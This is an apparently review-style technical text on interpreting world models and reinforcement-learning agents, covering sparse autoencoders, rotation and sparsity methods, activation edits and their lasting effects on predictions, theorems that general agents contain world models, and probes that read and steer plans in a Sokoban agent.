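Nobody has a list of the true features of a large network, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect measures. Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for language models, and concluded that two should not be used. Both are meant to test whether removing selected features has a targeted effect. At some settings, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made it worse. Chanin also built autoencoders for artificial activations with 16,384 known features. When many features were removed, one of the two measures was negatively correlated with the autoencoders' true quality.

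The other measures were better but struggled to separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder three times each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics showed differences between variants that stood out clearly from variation between training runs, and four of those measured reconstruction rather than meaning. The most reliable measure of meaning tested whether a few features could predict a human label, using 113 datasets instead of the original five.

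The audit concerned language models, but it is a reason to ignore small differences in the driving study. Tao and colleagues combined eleven tasks into an overall score, on which their spatial blocks got 0.589 and the next best method got 0.587. They trained each dictionary once per layer and used 66 validation images. Seven of the tasks also used the entire reconstruction and a readout trained on labels, so they test what information the dictionary preserved, not whether it separated that information into readable units. These two goals can conflict, as when the Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructed less than the ordinary one but located objects better.

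### Recovering individual variables with DSReg

Zheng and colleagues address the rotation problem with a method called DSReg. It assumes that each variable affects only some of the observed quantities, which they call the variable's footprint. If *p* affects only one sensor and *s* only another, then *m* and *n* each affect both, so the rotation with the fewest effects is the right one.

The method starts with a trained encoder that already recovers the true variables up to a linear transformation, as LeJEPA does under its Gaussian assumptions. The researchers freeze it and rescale its latents to be uncorrelated, with equal variance. Around each of many sample points, they fit a linear regression that predicts the observation from the latents, which gives a matrix $B_a$ of local effects. Finally they look for the rotation *R* that minimises

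$$\mathcal L(R) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{a=1}^{M} \lVert B_a R^\top\rVert_1 ,$$

where *M* is the number of sample points and the norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the effects. In the two-sensor example, with effects of size 1, the natural axes give a total of 2. Axes turned by 45 degrees give four effects of 0.71, a total of 2.83.

One version of this criterion counts nonzero effects. Zheng and colleagues prove that it recovers the variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables have the same footprint and effects don't cancel by coincidence. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, which allows for a variable like overall lighting that affects every pixel.

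On 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes with six variables such as wall colour and object size, the rotation raised the average correlation between each latent and its matched true variable from 0.640 to 0.921. A linear readout that used all the latents scored 0.861 both before and after, because a rotation loses no information. In another test with encoders trained on images, a few labelled examples were enough after the rotation to read a variable from a single latent with an R² of 0.88. Before the rotation, this readout was worse than guessing the average.

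The condition on footprints is restrictive for moving objects because the theorem counts a pixel as part of a variable's footprint if the variable ever affects it. If a ball travels over the whole screen, its horizontal and vertical positions can each affect every pixel, so they have identical footprints and the theorem offers no guarantee. In one of the image tests, Zheng and colleagues gave each object its own lane, which avoids this problem. The practical method may still work in harder cases because it measures effects locally, and at any moment horizontal and vertical movements change different edges of the ball. It improved results in a block-pushing task, although the researchers started from a rotated copy of the true state there, not from a learned encoder.

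### Training for sparse latents with LpWM

*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model whose latents are sparse from the start, whereas DSReg leaves the encoder as it is. The encoder's last step sets negative values to zero. One loss term trains the model to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and another pushes the latents towards a chosen distribution with many zeros. In most of the models, about 30% to 65% of the latent entries are nonzero. An arbitrary rotation would produce negative values and remove the zeros, so these latents have preferred axes.

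The clearest result comes from a simple navigation task in which a dot moves through zones with different force fields. Kuang and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the zone with 94–99% accuracy using only which entries were active, not their sizes. The sizes of the active entries were better for finding the dot's position. The set of active entries changed sharply at the zone boundaries even when the zones looked identical.

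"The dot has entered a zone that pushes it left" would be a useful explanation, and the force is invisible in any single image of that version. Someone could replace the feature by combining the dot's position with a map of the forces, but they would first have to make the map, which the model learned from experience. The planner compares predicted latent states with the goal, so the zone probably also influences its choices, but Kuang and colleagues did not edit the active pattern to check.

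The result was less tidy for a robot arm handling a cube. The active pattern changed whenever the arm moved (correlation 0.87), not when the gripper touched the cube (0.05) as the researchers had hoped. They added a loss that discourages the pattern from changing between neighbouring frames. At its strongest setting, the correlation was 0.40 with arm motion, 0.80 with cube motion and 0.61 with contact, while planning success stayed the same. They could only tell that this was an improvement because they already wanted a feature for contact, so their choice of loss depended on a feature they had named in advance, even though nobody labelled the training data.

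### Causal models of objects

COMET goes further and produces equations with named variables. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues) applies it to the Atari games Pong and Freeway. COMET detects the objects in each frame and searches for simple formulas that link their properties to values in the game console's memory. It then searches for formulas that predict how those values change, adding any new variable that appears in them. Finally, a language model suggests a name for each variable.

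In Pong, COMET found that the ball's vertical position is the value in memory cell 54 minus 14, and that cell 54 changes at each step by the value in cell 56. The language model correctly identified cell 56 as the ball's vertical speed. COMET thus found a quantity that no single frame shows and that nobody had listed beforehand, which the causal method of Yu and colleagues could not do.

However, the console's memory is part of the environment, not the agent, so COMET describes how Pong works, which may differ from what an agent has learned. Dillies and colleagues show an agent that reaches the maximum score in Pong but moves the wrong way once the enemy's paddle is hidden. The agent had learned to infer the ball's position from the enemy's paddle, which follows the ball. An explanation based on a correct model of the game would have wrongly described the agent as tracking the ball itself.

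COMET produced a similar error. It selected a formula in which the ball's speed directly drives the enemy's paddle, because this formula was simpler than the real rule and nearly always fitted the data. Changing the ball's speed in memory and watching the paddle would have exposed the error. Dillies and colleagues made such changes by hand to check their results, and plan to build them into the method. For a study of an agent's own world model, COMET's variables would be most useful as candidates to probe for.

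### Reading features out or training for them

Sparse autoencoders and DSReg work on a finished network, so they can explain an agent that is already in use. DSReg only rotates the coordinates. If the policy's first layer undoes the rotation, every action stays the same, and an explanation in the new coordinates still describes the original agent. A sparse autoencoder, however, reconstructs the activations imperfectly. Even the best one in the driving study missed about a quarter of the variance, and the policy may depend on the missing part. A simple check would be to replace the activations with their reconstruction and see whether the agent still chooses the same actions.

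Training for readable latents produces a different agent. The new agent may be easier to explain, but its explanations don't apply to the original, which may have relied on other information. For example, an operator can't find out why a robot dropped a cup by training a new robot with sparser latents. This limitation matters less to a developer who has not yet chosen a design.

Readable latents don't necessarily make an agent perform worse. In the navigation task with four zones and random goals, Kuang and colleagues' sparse model succeeded in 84.7% of trials and a comparable dense model in 65.3%. On a block-pushing task, sparse latents raised the success rate by up to 57 percentage points when the network that predicts the next state was of medium complexity. They made little difference with the largest networks, and the simplest network still performed poorly with them.

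Schmidt and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. World2vec can express its dynamics as a short list of polynomial terms, which people could read as equations, but its main control experiments used an ordinary neural network. World2vec scored 895 out of 1,000 on a reaching task, ahead of DreamerV3's 792, but only 232 on CartPole, where DreamerV3 scored 899. World2vec learned from random behaviour without rewards, while DreamerV3 trained on the tasks with rewards, so the CartPole gap can't be attributed to readability.

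Whichever approach researchers take, they still have to name the features afterwards. This is easiest for features that match something visible. Tao and colleagues could recognise a block for the rears of cars because its most active patches showed the rears of cars. A unit for "the door two corridors back is locked" would be much harder to recognise, since the images that activate it most might show only ordinary corridors. Researchers would have to compare what the agent had seen earlier, or check the simulator's hidden state, to find what those moments had in common.

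## Does changing a feature change what the model predicts?

A feature can be easy to find and name even though nothing in the network depends on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a case in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could extract the count from the activations for patches that contained objects, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's answer. Changing the activations for the same patches in the middle layers did affect the answer, even though the probe could barely extract the count from them. A plausible explanation is that the model gathers the count from the patches in its middle layers, and the patches in the final layer hold only a leftover copy.

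Leftover copies can spoil an edit even when the network does use the feature. Suppose two entries of a latent state both hold a ball's speed, but the model predicts the ball's next position from the first entry alone. If the first entry is noisier, with nine times the noise variance, the best linear probe gives the two entries weights of about 0.1 and 0.9. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by δ is

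$$\Delta u = \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,\delta .$$

For δ = 1, this raises the first entry by 0.12 and the second by 1.10. The probe's output rises by the intended 1, but the prediction changes by only about an eighth as much as it should. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to yield directions that fail when used for edits.

One check is to remove the probe's directions from the activations and see whether this does more damage than removing random directions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of recurrent networks that solve puzzles, found that the probe's directions mattered no more than random ones. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports that removing a set of directions linked to motion from V-JEPA 2, a video model, had 43 times the effect of removing random ones. Researchers therefore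 have to test each feature separately.

### Why lasting effects are a harder test

In a world model, each prediction becomes an input to the next, so editing a feature the model uses should have lasting effects. Suppose an edit raises a ball's speed from 1 to 2 cells per step. If the model uses the edited quantity as a speed, the predicted ball should be 1 cell ahead of the unedited one after one step and 8 cells ahead after eight. If the edit only shifted the ball in the next image, the gap would not grow, and it would close if the model later overwrote the change.

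For a small edit δ₀, *RolloutFaith* (September 2026) approximates the change that remains after *h* steps as

$$\delta_h \approx J_{h-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0 ,$$

where each matrix *J* describes how a small change in one state alters the next. If every step shrinks the change by a fifth, 17% is left after eight steps. If every step enlarges it by a tenth, the change more than doubles. The immediate effect of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its later effect.

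### The RolloutFaith experiments

The study covers DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM in Crafter, CartPole and CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Each test starts from real images. The model predicts four steps on its own, which gives errors time to build up. The researchers then edit its activations once, while it produces the next prediction, and let it run for eight more steps. An unedited copy runs with the same actions and random numbers, so any difference between the two comes from the edit.

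The researchers score both sets of predictions against the real images, from 0 to 100. The score measures the accuracy of the map tiles in Crafter, the overlap between the predicted and real outlines of the cart and pole in CartPole, and the accuracy of the terrain in CoinRun. With $q_i(h)$ for the score in test *i*, *h* steps after the edit, the immediate and sustained gains are

$$
\begin{aligned}
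\text{ISG} &= \mathbb E_i\big[q_i^{\text{edit}}(0) - q_i^{\text{none}}(0)\big]\\
\text{SSG@8} &= \mathbb E_i\left[\frac{\sum_{h=1}^{8} v_i(h)\,\big(q_i^{\text{edit}}(h) - q_i^{\text{none}}(h)\big)}{\sum_{h=1}^{8} v_i(h)}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $v_i(h)$ is 1 if the real image at that step can be scored and 0 if not. In one STORM test on CoinRun, an edit raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%, an immediate gain of 24.2 points. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it. The repaired prediction had got much worse, but it was still 8.7 points better than the unedited one.

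The most informative edit is the reference patch, which replaces the model's activations with those computed from the real observation. In DreamerV3, it replaces the numbers that define the prior with those of a posterior computed using the real image, and leaves the recurrent state *h* unchanged. The reference patch needs the correct activations for each test, so its purpose is to show how much editing at that point in the network can improve the prediction.

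The ten fitted editors had to work out a correction from the current observation and from training examples:

- Two added a direction computed from averages of training activations.
- Two reversed a probe, as in the speed example.
- Three predicted the correction as a mixture of a few common patterns. One of them was a small neural network.
- Two, LoReFT and Concept DAS, learned which directions to edit by checking the effect on the model's output.
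- One moved the activations along a path through activations seen in training.

The table gives gains in points over the unedited predictions.

| Model and environment | Reference patch, immediate | Reference patch, sustained | Best fitted editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, CartPole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
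| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, CartPole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, CartPole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch produced sustained gains in all nine combinations, so a single edit can have a lasting benefit in each of these models. It also beat the best fitted editor in eight combinations, even though the table shows whichever of the ten fitted editors did best on the test data, which biases the comparison in their favour. Many of the fitted editors' gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

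Two of the better results came from reversed probes. On STORM in Crafter, edits from a reversed probe produced a sustained gain of 2.06 points, while random edits of the same size lowered the score by 0.20. On DIAMOND in CoinRun, they produced a gain of 2.25 points, compared with 0.01 for random edits. Zhang's edits to IRIS lacked this comparison with random directions, which provides good evidence that a direction found by a probe can affect later predictions. But the probes were trained on descriptions of the whole visible scene, with 1,197 numbers in Crafter, so the results don't show that any single feature was responsible.

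The scores also depend on what appears in the model's predicted frames. The researchers had planned to include Breakout, but their detector found the ball in none of DreamerV3's 1,992 predicted frames. The latent state may still have encoded the ball, but scores based on those frames could not have reflected an edit to that encoding. The same problem would arise with a memory of a locked door two corridors back, because the door would be out of view.

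### Wrong direction, wrong size or wrong request

The fitted editors often failed on new episodes. In 68 of the 90 cases (ten editors in each of nine combinations), the sustained gain was lower on test data than on validation data. In 25 cases, the edit helped on validation data but did harm on test data. On DIAMOND in Crafter, for example, one of the reversed probes went from a gain of 4.63 points to a loss of 1.06. Some decline was likely, because the researchers used the validation data to choose each editor's settings, and Crafter had only 15 training events and 6 validation events.

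To find out why an editor failed, the researchers rescaled the reference patch to the length of the fitted edit. If the rescaled patch works and the fitted edit doesn't, the fitted direction is wrong. This happened with LoReFT on STORM in Crafter, where the fitted edit lost 1.07 points and the rescaled patch gained 3.43. If both do poorly and the full reference patch works, the fitted edit is too small. On DIAMOND in Crafter, LoReFT gained 0.18 points and the rescaled patch 0.48, compared with 10.76 for the full patch.

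An edit that is too small may also have the wrong direction. A second version of LoReFT, described below, also made edits that were too short on DIAMOND in Crafter. Lengthening them to match the reference patch turned a gain of 0.24 points into a loss of 3.39.

Fitted editors beat the reference patch only on DreamerV3 in CartPole, where LoReFT gained 3.22 points and the reference patch gained 0.92. The reference patch corrects the stochastic latent but leaves the recurrent state outdated, so other edits can outperform it. LoReFT may have learned to compensate for the outdated state.

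However, LoReFT's success is weak evidence about any particular feature. The researchers also ran the editors with a request to leave the visible scene unchanged. LoReFT still gained 3.22 points on DreamerV3 in CartPole, and wherever the paper lists its gains both with and without a requested change, the two agree to within 0.01 points. LoReFT seems to have learned a general correction to the model's predictions that doesn't depend on the request. In contrast, the reversed probe's gain on STORM in Crafter fell from 2.06 to 0.31 points when the request was to change nothing.

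The second version, Delayed LoReFT, was trained to improve the four predictions after the edit instead of the edited prediction itself:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{delayed}} = \frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}\ell\big(\hat x_{t+k},\,x_{t+k}\big),$$

where ℓ is the squared difference between the predicted and real images. It beat ordinary LoReFT on immediate gain in three of the nine combinations, on sustained gain over eight steps in five, and on gain over steps 17 to 24 in six. On DIAMOND in CartPole, the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points, but in CoinRun it fell from 0.39 to −1.17. Training for later effects can therefore help, though not reliably.

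### How an edit's effect reaches later predictions

To trace how an edit's effect reaches later predictions, the researchers made the edit as before, let the model take one step, and then restored one part of its state to the value it would have had without the edit. If the later gain disappears, that part was carrying the effect. They ran the model for 24 steps and averaged the gain *G* over steps 9 to 24. The loss from restoring component *c* is

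$$L_c = G(\text{edit}) - G(\text{edit, then restore } c).$$

As a check, restoring every part at once brought back the unedited predictions exactly. The table shows the clearest case for each model, with the average later gain in points.

| Model, environment and edit | Nothing restored | Newest frame or latent code restored | Older frames or memory restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter, reference patch | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
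| DreamerV3, CartPole, Delayed LoReFT | 4.95 | 4.77 | 0.28 |
| STORM, CartPole, reference patch | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DIAMOND, changing a feature affects the model's predictions through the newest generated frame. In DreamerV3, the effect passes through the recurrent state *h*, even though the edit was made to the stochastic latent *z*. In STORM, it passes through both the latent code and the transformer's stored history.

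Combining an edited part with an unedited one creates a state that the model would never reach on its own, and this mismatch could also affect the predictions. To check this, the researchers repeated the restorations after random edits of the same size in three of the nine combinations. For the DreamerV3 case in the table, restoring the memory removed 4.68 points of gain after the fitted edit but only 0.05 after a random one. Only five of the twelve such comparisons showed a clear difference, so the evidence for these pathways is strong in a few cases and suggestive in the rest.

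These results support starting with *h* when looking for lasting features in DreamerV3. In STORM, a researcher would have to examine the latent code and the stored history together, since neither accounts for the whole effect.

DIAMOND is a less promising place to look because its world model carries only the last four frames from one step to the next. Any information that lasts from step to step has to be in those images, where a person or a good image-recognition network could in principle find it.

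### One patch and twelve steps

The reference patch corrects a whole prediction. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tried something closer to editing a single feature. Their model predicts the motion of two discs that can collide with each other and the walls. It receives noisy positions and velocities instead of images, and summarises the situation in a recurrent state of 192 numbers. They wanted to make one change to that state, equivalent to one disc moving slightly faster to the right, and have the model predict what would follow.

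They first ran the model on 1,024 pairs of histories that were identical until one moment, when one velocity component of one disc differed. Subtracting the two hidden states in each pair gave 1,024 difference vectors, and a singular value decomposition found the *r* directions that best summarise them. A linear map *f* then learned to convert the physical state *s* and the requested change *e* into an amount along each direction. To make an edit, they add

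$$z^* = z + U_r\, f(s, e)$$

once, where the columns of $U_r$ are the chosen directions. The model then runs for 12 steps with no new observations and no further edits.

Each trial had to meet five criteria:

- The edited velocity is close to its intended value.
- Quantities derived from it, such as the discs' relative velocity, are also close to their correct values.
- The next 12 predicted states match a simulation of the altered situation.
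- The other positions and velocities stay as they were at the moment of the edit.
- The predicted motion obeys the simulator's physics, so the discs don't overlap or leave the arena.

A trained model passed if at least 80% of its trials met all five criteria, both in trials without collisions and in trials where the discs were due to collide. The median errors also had to be acceptable, and control edits had to produce the expected results. Liu and Chen required two of three trained models to pass.

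Four was the smallest number of directions that worked among those tried, and one and two both failed. The researchers then kept the procedure unchanged and applied it to three newly trained models. The success rates were 87% without collisions and 91% with collisions for the first model, 100% and 92% for the second, and 71% and 97% for the third, so two of the three passed. Random patches of the same size did not pass in any model. The directions found at step 7 also worked unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. The method could also change both velocity components of a disc together, although its map had been fitted only to changes made one at a time.

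The 80% requirement is less demanding than it sounds. In trials without collisions, the edited velocity could be off by about 0.14 to 0.16 and still pass, while the requested changes were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. An accurate model with no patch could therefore meet the first criterion for the two smaller changes. Random patches failed, so loose tolerances probably don't explain the whole result, but success rates for the largest changes alone would be more convincing.

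Loose tolerances may also explain why Liu and Chen's attempt to edit positions was inconclusive. The intended patch produced acceptable predictions, but so did a random patch and no patch. If the same tolerances applied, the allowed error was at least 0.21, which is more than the largest shift they tried (0.20).

Two discs have four velocity components between them, so one would expect four directions if the hidden state responded roughly linearly. But because of the rotation problem, a single direction need not correspond to a velocity, so the four directions are not four readable features. The effect of the edit also spreads quickly beyond them. In a linear approximation of one step, only 2–3% of its strength stayed within the four directions. A researcher who watched only those directions would lose track of most of the edit almost immediately, even while the model continued the altered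 motion correctly.

*RolloutFaith* included a version of this method among its ten editors. Its highest sustained gain was 1.09 points, on DreamerV3 in CartPole. It had at most 36 training events there, compared with Liu and Chen's 1,024 pairs, and the models were image-based. Liu and Chen had also trained their model on altered histories like those in the test, which are not normally part of the training data for an agent's world model.

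### From predictions to actions

None of these experiments measured what an agent would do. *RolloutFaith* fixed the actions in advance to compare the edited and unedited predictions, and Liu and Chen's model had no agent and received only zero actions. In DreamerV3, separate networks use the latent state to choose actions and to predict what comes next, so an edit may change the predictions without changing the policy's choice, or the reverse.

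*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies that work from images and instructions, uses "steerability" to mean whether a policy uses a signal to choose its actions. The test shifts an activation until the probe gives the value it would have in a different situation, then compares the policy's actions. For one such policy, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that removing features associated with recognisable concepts left the success rate at 93%, while removing features chosen for their link to the robot's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. The policy may also have stored the concepts elsewhere, but an explanation based on the removed concept features would have cited features the robot didn't need.

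A similar test would be simple to run on a Dreamer agent. A researcher would edit *h* to *h′* and measure how much the policy's choice changes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(a \mid h', z)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)\big].$$

The change should be larger than the effect of random edits, and it should make sense given what the edit represents. For example, if the edit represents a locked door, the agent should become more likely to take another route. Researchers have already used edits to steer agents' actions in the puzzle game Sokoban, but those agents had no separate world model.

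## Can this be done for agents with no built-in world model?

The Sokoban agents are model-free, but their networks may still contain an implicit world model, which is knowledge of the environment that a policy or value network acquires without being trained to predict it. Oh describes this knowledge as part of the geometry of a network's representations. It can be hard to recognise. An agent that always detours round a locked door may encode that the door won't open, or it may only have learned to turn left at doors of that colour, and in a single task its behaviour would be the same either way.

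### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

Such shortcuts stop working once an agent has to pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They define a model as the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

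The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules stay fixed, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent observes the state fully. The agent receives a goal along with its history and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher") or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must satisfy

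$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{agent}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\text{success} \mid \pi).$$

The failure rate δ is a form of regret, a measure of how far the agent falls short of the best policy.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. A researcher tells the robot to push the door ten times and make it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot has to commit to one alternative at the start. With *r* = 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent picks that. With *r* = 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. From this switch, the researcher can conclude, without seeing anyone push the door, that it opens about 70% of the time.

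An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which limits the accuracy of the estimate:

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, the error is at most 0.065 if a perfect agent can handle goals of depth 101. This limit rises only to 0.092 if the agent achieves half the best possible success rate, and falls to 0.032 if a perfect agent can handle depth 401. Long goals are therefore informative even when the agent often fails at them.

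The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door jams once in a hundred pushes, the limit on the error at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability of 0.01. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and the right choice is the same whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

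In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√*n*. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only low average regret and allows the agent to act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also allows randomness but needs δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half the best success rate even though its choices carry no information.

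Partial observability matters more for explanation, and the two extensions seem to disagree about it because they use different kinds of goals. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities are still recoverable, while Nayebi argues that low regret doesn't generally reveal them. Cifuentes uses goals about the true state, which the agent may be unable to see, so the agent could succeed without any sign that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of the observations, assuming that episodes restart and let the researcher repeat a history.

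Nayebi's main result for this setting is that an agent with low regret must remember the difference between histories that call for clearly different bets about what it will observe. For example, an agent that has to bet on which corridor holds the adversary can't treat the readings "left, left, right" and "right" alike. The result guarantees that the agent's internal state contains this distinction, provided that its tasks test it, but doesn't show how the network encodes it.

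The extraction procedure has limited use as a source of explanations. An observer could get the same probability by pushing the door repeatedly and counting the outcomes. The researcher also has to write the goals in terms of known states, so the procedure can't reveal a quantity that nobody has listed. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

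A more promising variation is to assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes. A robot that switched at *r* = 4 would be acting as if the door opened about 40% of the time, which might explain why it takes another route. But the researcher has then assumed, rather than proved, that the agent has a model.

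### What a single value leaves out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion earlier, in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. They studied agents that learn Q-values, where Q(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. They argued that a trained value function does not determine which outcomes the agent expects.

In their example, the agent starts at $s_0$ and can move to $s_1$ or $s_2$. In either state, one final action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Both opening moves therefore have a value of 2, so we can't tell from the values whether the agent expects to pass through $s_1$ or $s_2$.

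Yau and colleagues' remedy is to learn a second quantity during training. The belief map **H**(*s*, *a*) records how often the agent expects to visit each later combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it makes the matching update to the map:

$$\mathbf H(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf 1_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf H(s',a^*) - \mathbf H(s,a)\big)$$

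Here α is the learning rate, $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current combination, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. In the example, the maps for the two opening moves both add up to 2 points, but one has a visit to $s_1$ and the other has a visit to $s_2$.

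Yau and colleagues trained a weak blackjack player on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its belief map showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it expected to go bust more often than a well-trained player did. Simulating future hands would have shown the likely outcomes, but not this mistaken expectation.

The impossibility claim is broader than its proof, which concerns a single value. An observer who also had the values at $s_1$ and $s_2$, and knew where each action leads, could trace both routes. The remedy is also limited, because the exact match between map and values doesn't hold for neural networks that start from random weights, and the map can't help explain an agent trained without one. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting human concepts instead of raw states, so that an explanation of a chess move could mention a knight that will be pinned later.

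Their result is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues because the two start from different evidence. A value of 2 could mean a certain 2 points or an even chance of 4 points or none. A researcher who can set new goals could ask the agent to choose between earning 4 points and some other outcome of known probability. The agent's choice would help to tell the two cases apart, and enough such choices would determine the probabilities. An Atari agent trained on one score doesn't accept new goals, so a researcher who wants to know what it expects has to look inside the network or collect more information during training.

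### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent trained on 250 million moves. The agent has three recurrent layers, and each layer updates three times before every move. These updates are called ticks. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, so the researchers knew which part of the hidden state belonged to which square.

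The probes predicted two features of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Both features describe the agent more than its environment. The labels came from what the agent did later in the episode, much like the strategy labels that Acharya and colleagues used.

A linear probe with 160 weights, using only the 32 numbers for one square, did far better than similar probes trained on the visible board. The decoded arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. These routes are the result of a calculation the network has already done. Because the whole board is visible, they contain no hidden fact about the environment, and an observer could work them out by running a copy of the agent.

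To see how the plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes became better at predicting what the agent would later do. In individual puzzles, planned routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Sometimes a short route appeared first but was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. The researchers also compared versions of the agent saved during training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only when the probes could read its plans well.

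The edits test whether the plans drive behaviour. Bush and colleagues designed 25 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected the puzzles to expand each set to 200. The agent normally chose the short route. At every step, they added the probe's "never" direction to the hidden state at squares on the short route. They also added a movement direction at the start of the long route until the agent took it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. The control edits used randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

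| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Unlike the edits to explicit world models, these edits produce a specific, predicted change in the agent's behavior over a whole episode. However, in layer 3, the random probes used as controls averaged 27.8% success on the agent's route, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With only five probes, at least one must have succeeded in roughly 70% of the puzzles or more. This is probably because the experimenters chose where to edit as well as what to add, and disturbing the squares on the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. Edits to the box's route in layer 3 are more convincing, since random probes almost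 never worked there.

### Harder puzzles and readable channels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on difficult puzzles not designed for the purpose. A probe with perfect predictions would have an F1 score of 100. They also edited the hidden state at one square to change the agent's next move there, and counted how often the agent made the intended move. The best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked, since some would have pushed a box straight into a dead end.

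| Feature | Probe accuracy (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The feature "the agent is going to move that box next" is easy to understand and fairly easy to read from the network, but editing it hardly ever changed the agent's behaviour. Editing the feature for the agent's direction worked much less well here than in Bush and colleagues' experiments. In their puzzles, the agent had to walk a long way before it reached any box. In ordinary play, it mostly moves in order to push boxes, so its route probably follows from its plan for the boxes.

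This work also produced an explanation that no observer could get from the board. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before its first push, which looks like a fault. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. When they rewarded the agent slightly for standing still, it replaced part of the walking with waiting and spent as many steps in loops as before. These results suggest that the agent circles to gain time for planning. The board looks the same at the start and end of a loop, but the hidden state has changed.

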